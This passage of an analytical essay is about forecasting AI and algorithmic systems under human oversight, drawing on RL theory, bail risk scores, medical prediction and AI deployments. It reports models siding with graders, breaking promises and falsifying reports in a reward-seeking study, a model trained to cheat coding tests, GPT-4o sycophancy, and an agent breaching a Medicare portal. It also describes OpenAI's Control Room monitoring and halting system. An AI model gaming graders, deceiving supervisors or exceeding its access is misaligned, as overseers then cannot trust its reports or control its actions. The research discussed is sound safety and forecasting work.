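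The theory is weakest for policy-gradient methods, which developers usually use to train language models. These methods directly raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest one, REINFORCE, in an environment where the override makes an action *more* likely to happen the lower its probability under the policy. The available rewards were 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa kept choosing the action with the highest reward and averaged −0.46, while evolution strategies learned to exploit the reversal and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE did neither and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

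### When a system asks for oversight

In the cases so far, the supervisor imposed every override. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a system that can decide whether to allow one. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a layer that chooses at each step whether to act (*play*) or defer (*ask*), while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The agent's proposed action goes ahead unless the system asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the system down.

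In Overman and Bayati's model, a human who chooses to oversee can't stop a system that acts without deferring. They chose this rule to isolate the system's incentive to defer, but it doesn't fit coding agents that users can interrupt at any time.

Their main result needs two conditions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, in which the expected returns of the AI and the human have the form

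$$V^{AI} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{AI}(\pi_H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{H}(\pi_{AI}).$$

The AI and the human share the term $\Phi$, and neither can affect its own $U$. The other condition, the "ask-burden assumption", is that $U^H$ doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the AI then gains by playing instead of asking, its gain must come from $\Phi$, which the human shares. Since $U^H$ doesn't fall either, the human can't lose.

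The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then adds very little, because anything that helps one player helps the other by definition. If each player's reward also has a private part of up to $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ when the AI gains. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that loss can reach 40, four times the reward for reaching the goal in Overman and Bayati's grid experiment.

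Cooperation also isn't the only stable outcome. The penalty in that experiment is 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, both players receive:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is clearly best for the AI to ask before acting and for the human to oversee it. But asking is wasted effort if the human always trusts the AI, and so is overseeing if the AI always acts without asking. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible exists, but not that learning will always find it.

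How easily the AI learns to ask depends on how likely the action is to cause harm. If harm is certain, the AI does better by asking as long as the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. If only 1 in 100 such actions causes harm, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the human has to oversee more than 20% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, the AI never does better by asking. A system with these incentives could therefore learn to defer on obvious dangers but not on rare ones.

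In the grid experiment, the players intervened about half the time at first, but learned to intervene at only 28.2% of steps and avoid all unsafe moves. Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one playing the AI and the other the human, on 114 scenarios with software tools, and tested them on 30 others. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

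This shows that two language models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't test how people would behave. The simulated oversight also prevented the harm every time, whereas real reviewers often approve dangerous commands.

### What carries over to language models

A language model's weights don't normally change while someone is using it. A refused command can still affect the rest of the session, because it becomes part of the text the model responds to. It can also affect later sessions if the user saves an instruction, and later models if the developer trains on the record. The convergence theorems don't directly cover any of these cases, because they apply to algorithms that store a separate value for every action in every state and never stop trying each one.

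Language models are also trained on text about graders, monitors and shutdown, so they can respond to these forms of supervision even if nobody has ever overridden them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, while another read the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the difference

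$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. The documents need to set the two against each other because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

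The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. If deployed models behave like the late checkpoint, a company could change its system's behaviour just by changing what the model believes about monitoring. A test that appears to reward honesty would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves when nobody seems to be checking.

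The method passed most checks on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, but it often failed to identify the one trained to please users. It also detected a difference in a model whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught it to cheat on coding tests. In short Python tasks, that model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

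Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and that fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. They also cite several developers' reports of models trying to get around the checks on their work. Together, the experiment and these reports are good reason not to assume that language models ignore supervision as Q-learning does. But the experiment changed what the models believed about a grader, not how often people overrode them, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much a month of refused commands would change the next model.

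## Organisations that override, reconfigure or withdraw a system

Two courts that use the same computer-generated risk score may jail very different people if one lets judges ignore the score and the other requires them to follow it. Organisations also decide who can change a system's settings and who can shut it down, and they can take anywhere from seconds to months to act on a problem.

For a system that gives advice, a simple forecast is

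$$\text{expected outcome} = \sum_g w_g\big[c_g A_g + (1-c_g) D_g\big].$$

Here $g$ is a kind of case, $w_g$ is its share of all cases, and $c_g$ is the share of those cases in which people follow the advice. $A_g$ is the average outcome when they follow it, and $D_g$ is the average when they don't. A model-only forecast sets every $c_g$ to 1. That is reasonable if the advice is binding. Otherwise, the forecaster has to estimate how often people will depart from it and in which cases. Criminal courts provide the longest record of what happens when a forecaster skips this estimate.

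### A simulation of bail without discretion

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial, partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make this prediction and simulated what would happen if its ranking of defendants determined who went to jail. In the simulation, a court could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

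The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour is on record, and use the algorithm to select the riskiest of them for jail until the overall jailing rate matched that of the strict judges. If the people still free committed fewer crimes than those the strict judges released, the algorithm's selections were better than the judges'.

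Kleinberg and colleagues also considered that judges might care about something other than the predicted outcome, such as violent crime or racial inequity. The simulated gains held for every category of crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. But all of these results describe a court in which the ranking decides, so they don't forecast what judges would do if they received the ranking as advice.

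### What happened in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, but judges could still depart from it. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose somewhat.

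In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing for nonviolent felonies to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. Judges had the final say. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for a recommended alternative to incarceration. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

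To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed for offenders who were eligible for a score and for those who weren't. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same because judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores, which offset the shorter ones they gave to people with low scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gains in public safety.

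Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. Judges therefore made only about a quarter of the change the algorithm recommended, in a group that was predicted to account for many of the gains.

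An overall compliance rate can't capture this. Suppose an algorithm recommends jailing 100 people whom judges would have released and releasing 100 low-risk people whom they would have jailed. Of the people it recommends jailing, 60 are young and have a 50% chance of reoffending, and 40 are older and have a 25% chance. The low-risk people have a 10% chance.

| How judges respond | Crimes prevented | Crimes added | Net reduction |
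|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Follow a random half | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Jail all 40 older people but only 10 of the young, and release 50 low-risk people | 15 | 5 | 10 |

In both of the last two rows, judges follow half of the recommendations, but the benefit is a third smaller when they mostly reject the ones about young people.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested two other explanations. They found that prison made people less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing, which is evidence against the first explanation, that prison increased reoffending and so cancelled the benefit of jailing riskier people. The second was that the scores were too inaccurate to help. Even the researchers' own improved version explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it separated many higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Some of the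 disappointing results may therefore be due to inaccurate scores, or to judges already knowing much of the information in them.

Neither state directly tested the published simulation, which used data from New York City and a different algorithm. Virginia's scores were for sentencing, where judges weigh blame and punishment as well as future risk. So we can't conclude that the algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues would have failed in New York. But the assumption that better predictions would lead to the decisions they implied did fail in both states.

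### What a model of judges would have needed

A minimal model treats the judge as weighing two costs. The judge jails a defendant if

$$r \times C > J,$$

where $r$ is the judge's estimate of the risk, $C$ is how bad the judge considers a new crime and $J$ how bad the judge considers jailing this person. A risk score changes only $r$.

Suppose a judge considers a new crime ten times as bad as jailing a 40-year-old, and so jails a 40-year-old only when the risk of a new crime is above 10%. The same judge considers jail three times as harmful for a 19-year-old, which raises the threshold to 30%. If a risk score corrects the judge's estimate for the 40-year-old from 5% to 15%, the decision changes. An equally large correction for the 19-year-old, from 15% to 25%, doesn't change the decision because the estimate is still below 30%.

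Before Virginia introduced its scores, a forecaster could have estimated these thresholds by comparing how judges had sentenced younger and older people with the same predicted risk. This would have shown that judges were unlikely to follow many of the recommendations. It would also have helped distinguish judges who want to jail fewer people in general from those who disagree with the algorithm about who is dangerous. The first group will release more people than the algorithm recommends but may agree about who is most dangerous. The second group will change the ranking, which can make the results better or worse.

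The consequences for the judge matter too. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. A Minneapolis Fed article on the economist Alex Albright's research describes how this imbalance can push decision-makers towards harshness. A recommendation to release someone may then matter because it protects the judge from blame. Albright studied a period in Kentucky when the recommendations changed but the predictions shown to judges didn't, and found that the recommendations affected decisions independently of the predictions.

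Something similar may have happened with Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders, which allowed judges to exceed the usual sentencing range for high-risk people but gave them no new authority to go below it. Sentence lengths and incarceration rates both fell overall, although the rules alone would have led people to expect longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from political attack, but they couldn't confirm this.

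Judges may also use a score to justify a decision they want to make for other reasons. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described citing scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify harsher measures, while under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers, who administer the assessments, can also override the results, so the judge may not be the first person to do so. A forecaster who models only judges could mistake an officer's changes for the algorithm's advice.

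### Randomising what judges see

A randomised trial can test fairly directly whether a score changes decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, in some cases but not others. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

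The trial provides more direct evidence than before-and-after comparisons, but its data were preliminary and came from one county. It might also understate the effect of adopting a score everywhere, because judges may apply what they learn from the scores in some cases to cases without them.

*Triage Score* (2026), based on a newer trial of the same score in Utah, sets out how to compare judges alone, judges with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. The method estimates what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. This requires knowing what influenced the judge, since a judge might have jailed someone for a reason missing from the data. So the researchers recorded all the information judges had when they decided.

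The difference between the estimates for the algorithm alone and for judges alone corresponds to what Kleinberg and colleagues simulated. A court that adopts the score as advice gets the difference between judges with the algorithm and judges alone. If it measures both differences, it can see how much its judges' discretion adds or takes away.

### A developer withdraws its own update

A developer can change or remove a system for everyone who uses it. On 24 April 2025, a Thursday, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew beforehand:

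| Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Experts who tried the model | Some thought it felt "slightly" off |
| Release test for flattery | None existed |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' impressions, but decided that users' positive reactions mattered more. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

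The trial with users was not fully independent of the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update added a training reward based on these ratings, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a trial scored partly by those ratings makes the result look like an improvement. OpenAI could therefore have correctly forecast from the trial that users would like the new version and still missed the behaviour that later made it withdraw the update.

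OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Such changes also make forecasts harder to check, as the deployment simulations for later ChatGPT models showed.

The chance that a developer will withdraw an update gives a forecast two distinct outcomes as well as changing its average. Suppose the old version flatters users in 4% of replies and the new one in 10%, with a 20% chance that the developer will go back to the old version after four days. Over a 30-day month, the rate will be 10% if the update stays and 4.8% if it is withdrawn. The average forecast is just under 9%, which matches neither outcome. Reporting the two rates with their probabilities is more useful than reporting the average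 alone.

The 20% is hard to estimate. OpenAI counted five major GPT-4o updates in about a year and withdrew one of them. On that evidence alone, the underlying withdrawal rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. After the withdrawal, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for flattery. If it keeps those promises, it should stop more bad updates before release and need to withdraw fewer than its past record suggests.

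### Looser review in Utah's acne pilot

Forecasting is much easier when an organisation announces in advance how its oversight will change. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. Physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, they review decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), which limits how much harm a mistake can do.

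To see how the stages affect patients, suppose that 2,000 patients take part, with one prescription each, and that the AI gets 4% of prescriptions wrong and physicians spot 70% of the errors they review. Both rates are invented. Suppose also that the weekly sample covers 10% of prescriptions, a share taken from Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions. In that pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals of each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

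| Stage | Patients | Wrong prescriptions | Reach patients | Nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 16 | 16 | 4.8 |
| Weekly sample | 1,500 | 60 | 60 | 55.8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 80 | 77.2 | 61.8 |

The AI is equally accurate throughout. When physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the share of patients who receive a wrong one rises from 1.2% to 4%, but physicians still correct 70% of the errors eventually. When they switch to sampling, the share stays at 4%, but they correct only 7% of the errors. A forecaster who extended the first stage's results to all 2,000 patients would expect 24 wrong prescriptions to reach them, less than a third of the true number.

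Good results in the first stage are also weak evidence that the AI is safe enough for looser review. At these rates, there is a 6% chance that physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. Finding none would only let them rule out an error rate above about 4.3%, after allowing for the errors they miss. By the 500th patient they would expect to have found 14 errors, but the total could be 20 if they catch 70% of errors, or 70 if they catch only 20%. To find out what share they catch, someone has to plant known errors, as in the test of paid reviewers with dangerous commands.

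The weekly sample can still warn the state or the company that something is wrong. In the invented example, each error has a $0.10 \times 0.70 = 0.07$ chance of coming to light. If the state pauses the pilot after the third such error, the expected number of wrong prescriptions before it acts is

$$\frac{3}{0.07} \approx 43.$$

On average, 43 patients get a wrong prescription before the third discovery, regardless of how often the AI makes mistakes. If an update doubles the error rate, the third discovery comes in half the time, but the average stays the same. To reduce it, the state would have to sample more prescriptions, improve the review or act after fewer discoveries. The calculation assumes that physicians review each week's sample promptly. Any backlog adds errors, and the number added increases with the error rate.

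### Delay as part of the forecast

If errors continue until someone stops the system, their number is roughly

$$\text{errors per hour} \times (\text{time to notice} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time to carry out}).$$

OpenAI took about two days after the full release of the GPT-4o update to notice the problem, and one more to restore the old version. Developers have since built much faster ways to stop a model, at least in their own research.

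OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research jobs, such as training runs and tests of agents, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, another model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If the monitor detects a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk. It sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and when the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of these permissions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate it.

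If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests by default. An outage therefore can't leave a dangerous job running unchecked, but it will interrupt harmless jobs.

The 35 seconds cover only the last of the three delays. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action per minute, the monitor takes 20 minutes to detect the problem, and a person takes 10 minutes to decide whether to halt the agent. The agent would take about 30.6 harmful actions before it stopped. Making the halt instantaneous would prevent 0.6 of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 10. If the monitor can pause a job by itself, most of the 10-minute decision delay disappears, so a forecaster needs to know which problems trigger an automatic pause.

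A program that the agent has already launched, such as one that deletes files, could also keep running after the model's output is stopped. The figure also does not apply to ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, while OpenAI says it has separate ways of taking its public services offline.

When an agent affects another organisation, that organisation can't respond until it finds out, so how long that takes also matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. We can't infer from the delay how long the agent had access.

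This kind of delay can matter even if the developer stops its agent at once. Suppose a breach reveals a weakness that outsiders have a 1% chance of exploiting each week until the portal's owner fixes it. If the owner learns of the weakness and fixes it within a week, the total risk is 1%, but if that takes 13 weeks, the risk is about 12%. A forecast of harm from such incidents therefore needs at least two response times, the time the developer takes to stop the agent and the time the affected organisation takes to repair the damage.

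## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Suppose a developer forecasts that its new coding agent will falsely report that it has finished its work in 200 of every 100,000 sessions. Its engineers find the cause, fix it and release the agent, and the observed rate is 20 in 100,000. The lower rate doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast was for the agent without the fix, and the developer never released that version.

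A bad forecaster can use the same defence. The observed rate is

$$\text{rate without the fix} \times (1 - \text{share of failures the fix prevents}).$$

Suppose a developer forecasts a failure rate of 200, applies a fix, and then observes a rate of 20. The forecast may have been correct, in which case the fix prevented 90% of failures. It is also possible that the rate without the fix would have been 25, so that the forecast was eight times too high and the fix prevented only 20% of failures. The developer cannot tell which is true from the observed rate alone. The same ambiguity arises whenever a developer acts on a forecast of misbehaviour before release.

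A forecast is *self-defeating* if people's reactions to it make it less likely to come true, and *self-fulfilling* if they make it more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such forecasts, gives an everyday example of each. Drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. A video site that predicts someone will like a video shows it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

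### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if it allows for people's reactions to it.

In an invented example, a coding agent warns users before each task that there is a chance $\theta$ of an error in the finished work. Without a warning, 12% of tasks end with an error that nobody has corrected. Each percentage point in the warning makes users check a little more, which lowers this rate by half a point:

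$$R(\theta) = 0.12 - 0.5\,\theta.$$

If the forecast in the warning is 12%, the actual rate is 6%, but if the forecast is 8%, the actual rate is also 8% and the forecast comes true. At least one forecast will come true whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

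Rules with a fixed limit break this condition. For example, a company might withdraw an agent whenever its predicted error rate is above 10%, while users otherwise ignore the warning. No forecast then comes true if any forecast above 10% leads to no errors and any forecast of 10% or less leads to an error rate of 12%.

The founding paper of this field, also called *Performative Prediction*, extends the idea to machine learning. In it, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

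$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right].$$

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right].$$

Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model. In the example, $\theta$ is the number in the warning, the loss is the Brier score, and the stable point is 8%. A developer who starts with 12% and repeatedly replaces the warning with the latest observed rate gets 6%, 9%, 7.5%, 8.25%, gradually approaching 8%. If users reacted three times as strongly, a warning of 12% would eliminate errors. The next warning would be 0%, errors would return to 12%, and the warning would keep alternating between 12% and 0%.

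Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining settles down. They call $\mathcal{D}$ *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if changing the parameters by some amount moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount. (They measure the movement by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one has to shift one distribution to turn it into the other.) The loss must also curve upwards in $\theta$ by at least $\gamma$, and its gradient must change at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data. Retraining then converges to a single stable point if

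$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the Brier score in this example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the limit is 1. The first group of users has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and the second has 1.5. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their details to get better credit scores, retraining also converged when they reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted very strongly. But the researchers chose the reactions themselves, so this doesn't show how strongly real people react.

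A stable forecast need not have the best score:

| Warning | Tasks that end with an error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 0.120 |
| 8% (stable) | 8% | 0.074 |
| 12% | 6% | 0.060 |
| 18.5% (optimal) | 2.75% | 0.052 |

The warning with the best score is nearly seven times too high. It scores well because it makes users so careful that errors become rare, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule when the forecast can't affect the outcome, but here it rewards exaggerated warnings.

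Steering happens to reduce errors in this example, but a good score doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose users give up on tasks exactly as often as the warning says the tasks will fail, so every forecast comes true. Warnings of 0% and 100% both get a perfect score, though every task succeeds under the first and fails under the second. A warning of 50% is also correct on average, but it gets the worst possible score here, 0.25. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves this last point much more generally, showing that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes, even within finely divided groups, and still have the highest performative risk.

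The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. Real users would probably stop believing a warning that was seven times too high, so the exaggeration would stop working.

### Accurate scores and worse-off patients

Medicine has the most experience with this problem because doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and many of the patients stay stable, so the alert appears to have overestimated the risk. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in the title of a 2019 paper that prognostic models "will be victims of their own success".

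A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a score that predicts six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best prospects. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours because they die sooner, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to radiation.

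Invented numbers for 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients show both mechanisms:

| | Sepsis alert | Radiotherapy score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes before, high-risk group | 40 | 60 |
| Bad outcomes before, low-risk group | 10 | 40 |
| Change in treatment | High-risk group gains it | High-risk group loses it |
| Bad outcomes after, high-risk group | 20 | 80 |
| Bad outcomes after, low-risk group | 10 | 40 |
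| AUC before | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| AUC after | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a risk score separates patients. It is the chance that a random patient with a bad outcome had a higher score than a random patient without one, counting ties as half. The sepsis alert prevents 20 bad outcomes, and its AUC falls because high-risk and low-risk patients fare more alike. The AUC of the radiotherapy score rises because the 20 extra deaths it causes widen the gap between those groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw the alert and keep the radiotherapy score.

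Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match observed rates, would reveal that something had changed. But the sepsis alert predicts 40 bad outcomes where 20 occur, and the radiotherapy score predicts 60 where 80 occur, so both fail the test even though outcomes were better than predicted in one case and worse in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if treatment doesn't change or the change has no effect on the outcome. A score that is calibrated both before and after deployment therefore hasn't improved anyone's treatment. Their proof covers a simple case with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and they leave more complicated policies to future work.

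Retraining can make either problem worse. In the sepsis example, a retrained alert would predict a 20% risk for the high-risk group. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, they would stop treating this group and its rate would return to 40%. In the self-fulfilling case, retraining reinforces the error. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO improves enough to save some of them, nobody finds out, because nobody in this group receives it. Similarly, a company that stops using an AI agent for a kind of task after a bad forecast would lose the evidence it needs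 to reverse the decision.

These cases are hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful scores can gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. Real records are harder to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) mentions a model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration whose alerts became less likely to be followed by the predicted event. The model may have got worse, or staff may have prevented more of the events. Research described in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* also found that adjusting care in response to a model can undermine the assumptions behind that model and others.

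### Users who change over months

People's skills and habits also change as they use a system, so the same warning or alert can have a different effect a year later. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose a framework for describing this, called Residual Human States. It separates what someone achieves with AI now from the skill, reliance, biases and judgement they bring to the next task. The effect of a history of use $\Gamma$, compared with an alternative history $\Gamma^c$, is

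$$\Delta X(\tau) = X_\tau(\Gamma) - X_\tau(\Gamma^c),$$

where $X_\tau$ is the person's state a time $\tau$ after the interaction ends. The alternative may be working without AI or using it differently. The framework specifies what to compare but doesn't predict the result, so its value for forecasting depends on the evidence. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply it to four earlier experiments.

In one experiment, 86 medical students practised diagnosis with or without a simulated AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of case. When they later worked without help, the students who had used the AI got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% for the students who hadn't. They did slightly better on the cases where the AI had been right, making almost no errors compared with about 2%. A supervisor who learned the job alongside an AI system could therefore miss the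 errors it tends to make.

In a second experiment, some medical students received an AI's advice and also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. They later scored 56% on cases with a hidden diagnostic rule, compared with 48% for students who had received only the advice. But the correct answer to all these cases was "positive", so the feedback may just have made students more likely to give that answer. Across all cases, the two groups scored about the same.

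In the third experiment, school students' performance with an AI tutor was a poor guide to what they could do alone. The tutor raised their scores on mathematics practice by 36 percentage points, but in an exam without AI minutes later, they scored 0.4 points lower than students who had practised without the tutor, with an interval from 4.2 points lower to 3.3 higher.

Only the fourth experiment followed people for longer. It included 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Immediately after the conversations, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower on a 100-point scale among people who had discussed it with an AI system designed to correct it than among people who had a neutral AI conversation. After two months the gap had shrunk to 20.8 points. The first group's belief rose by only 6.0 points over that time, so forgetting what they had learned can't explain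 the whole 15.8-point drop. The other 9.8 points came from the comparison group, whose belief fell without any correction. Part of that fall may be a statistical artefact of selecting each person's strongest misconception, and the exact split depends on assumptions about people who dropped out.

This is limited evidence about lasting change, because it concerns one conversation and a two-month follow-up. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite an observational study in which doctors who had routinely worked with AI then found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. *From model failure to system harm* reports that people accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. None of these findings covers how an AI agent's supervisor changes over a year, but they are a good reason not to assume that a catch rate measured at launch will last. If an agent's error rate falls from 2%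 to 1% while the share of errors its supervisor catches falls from 60% to 20%, the share of its work with an uncaught error stays at 0.8%.

### Naming the policy and keeping a comparison

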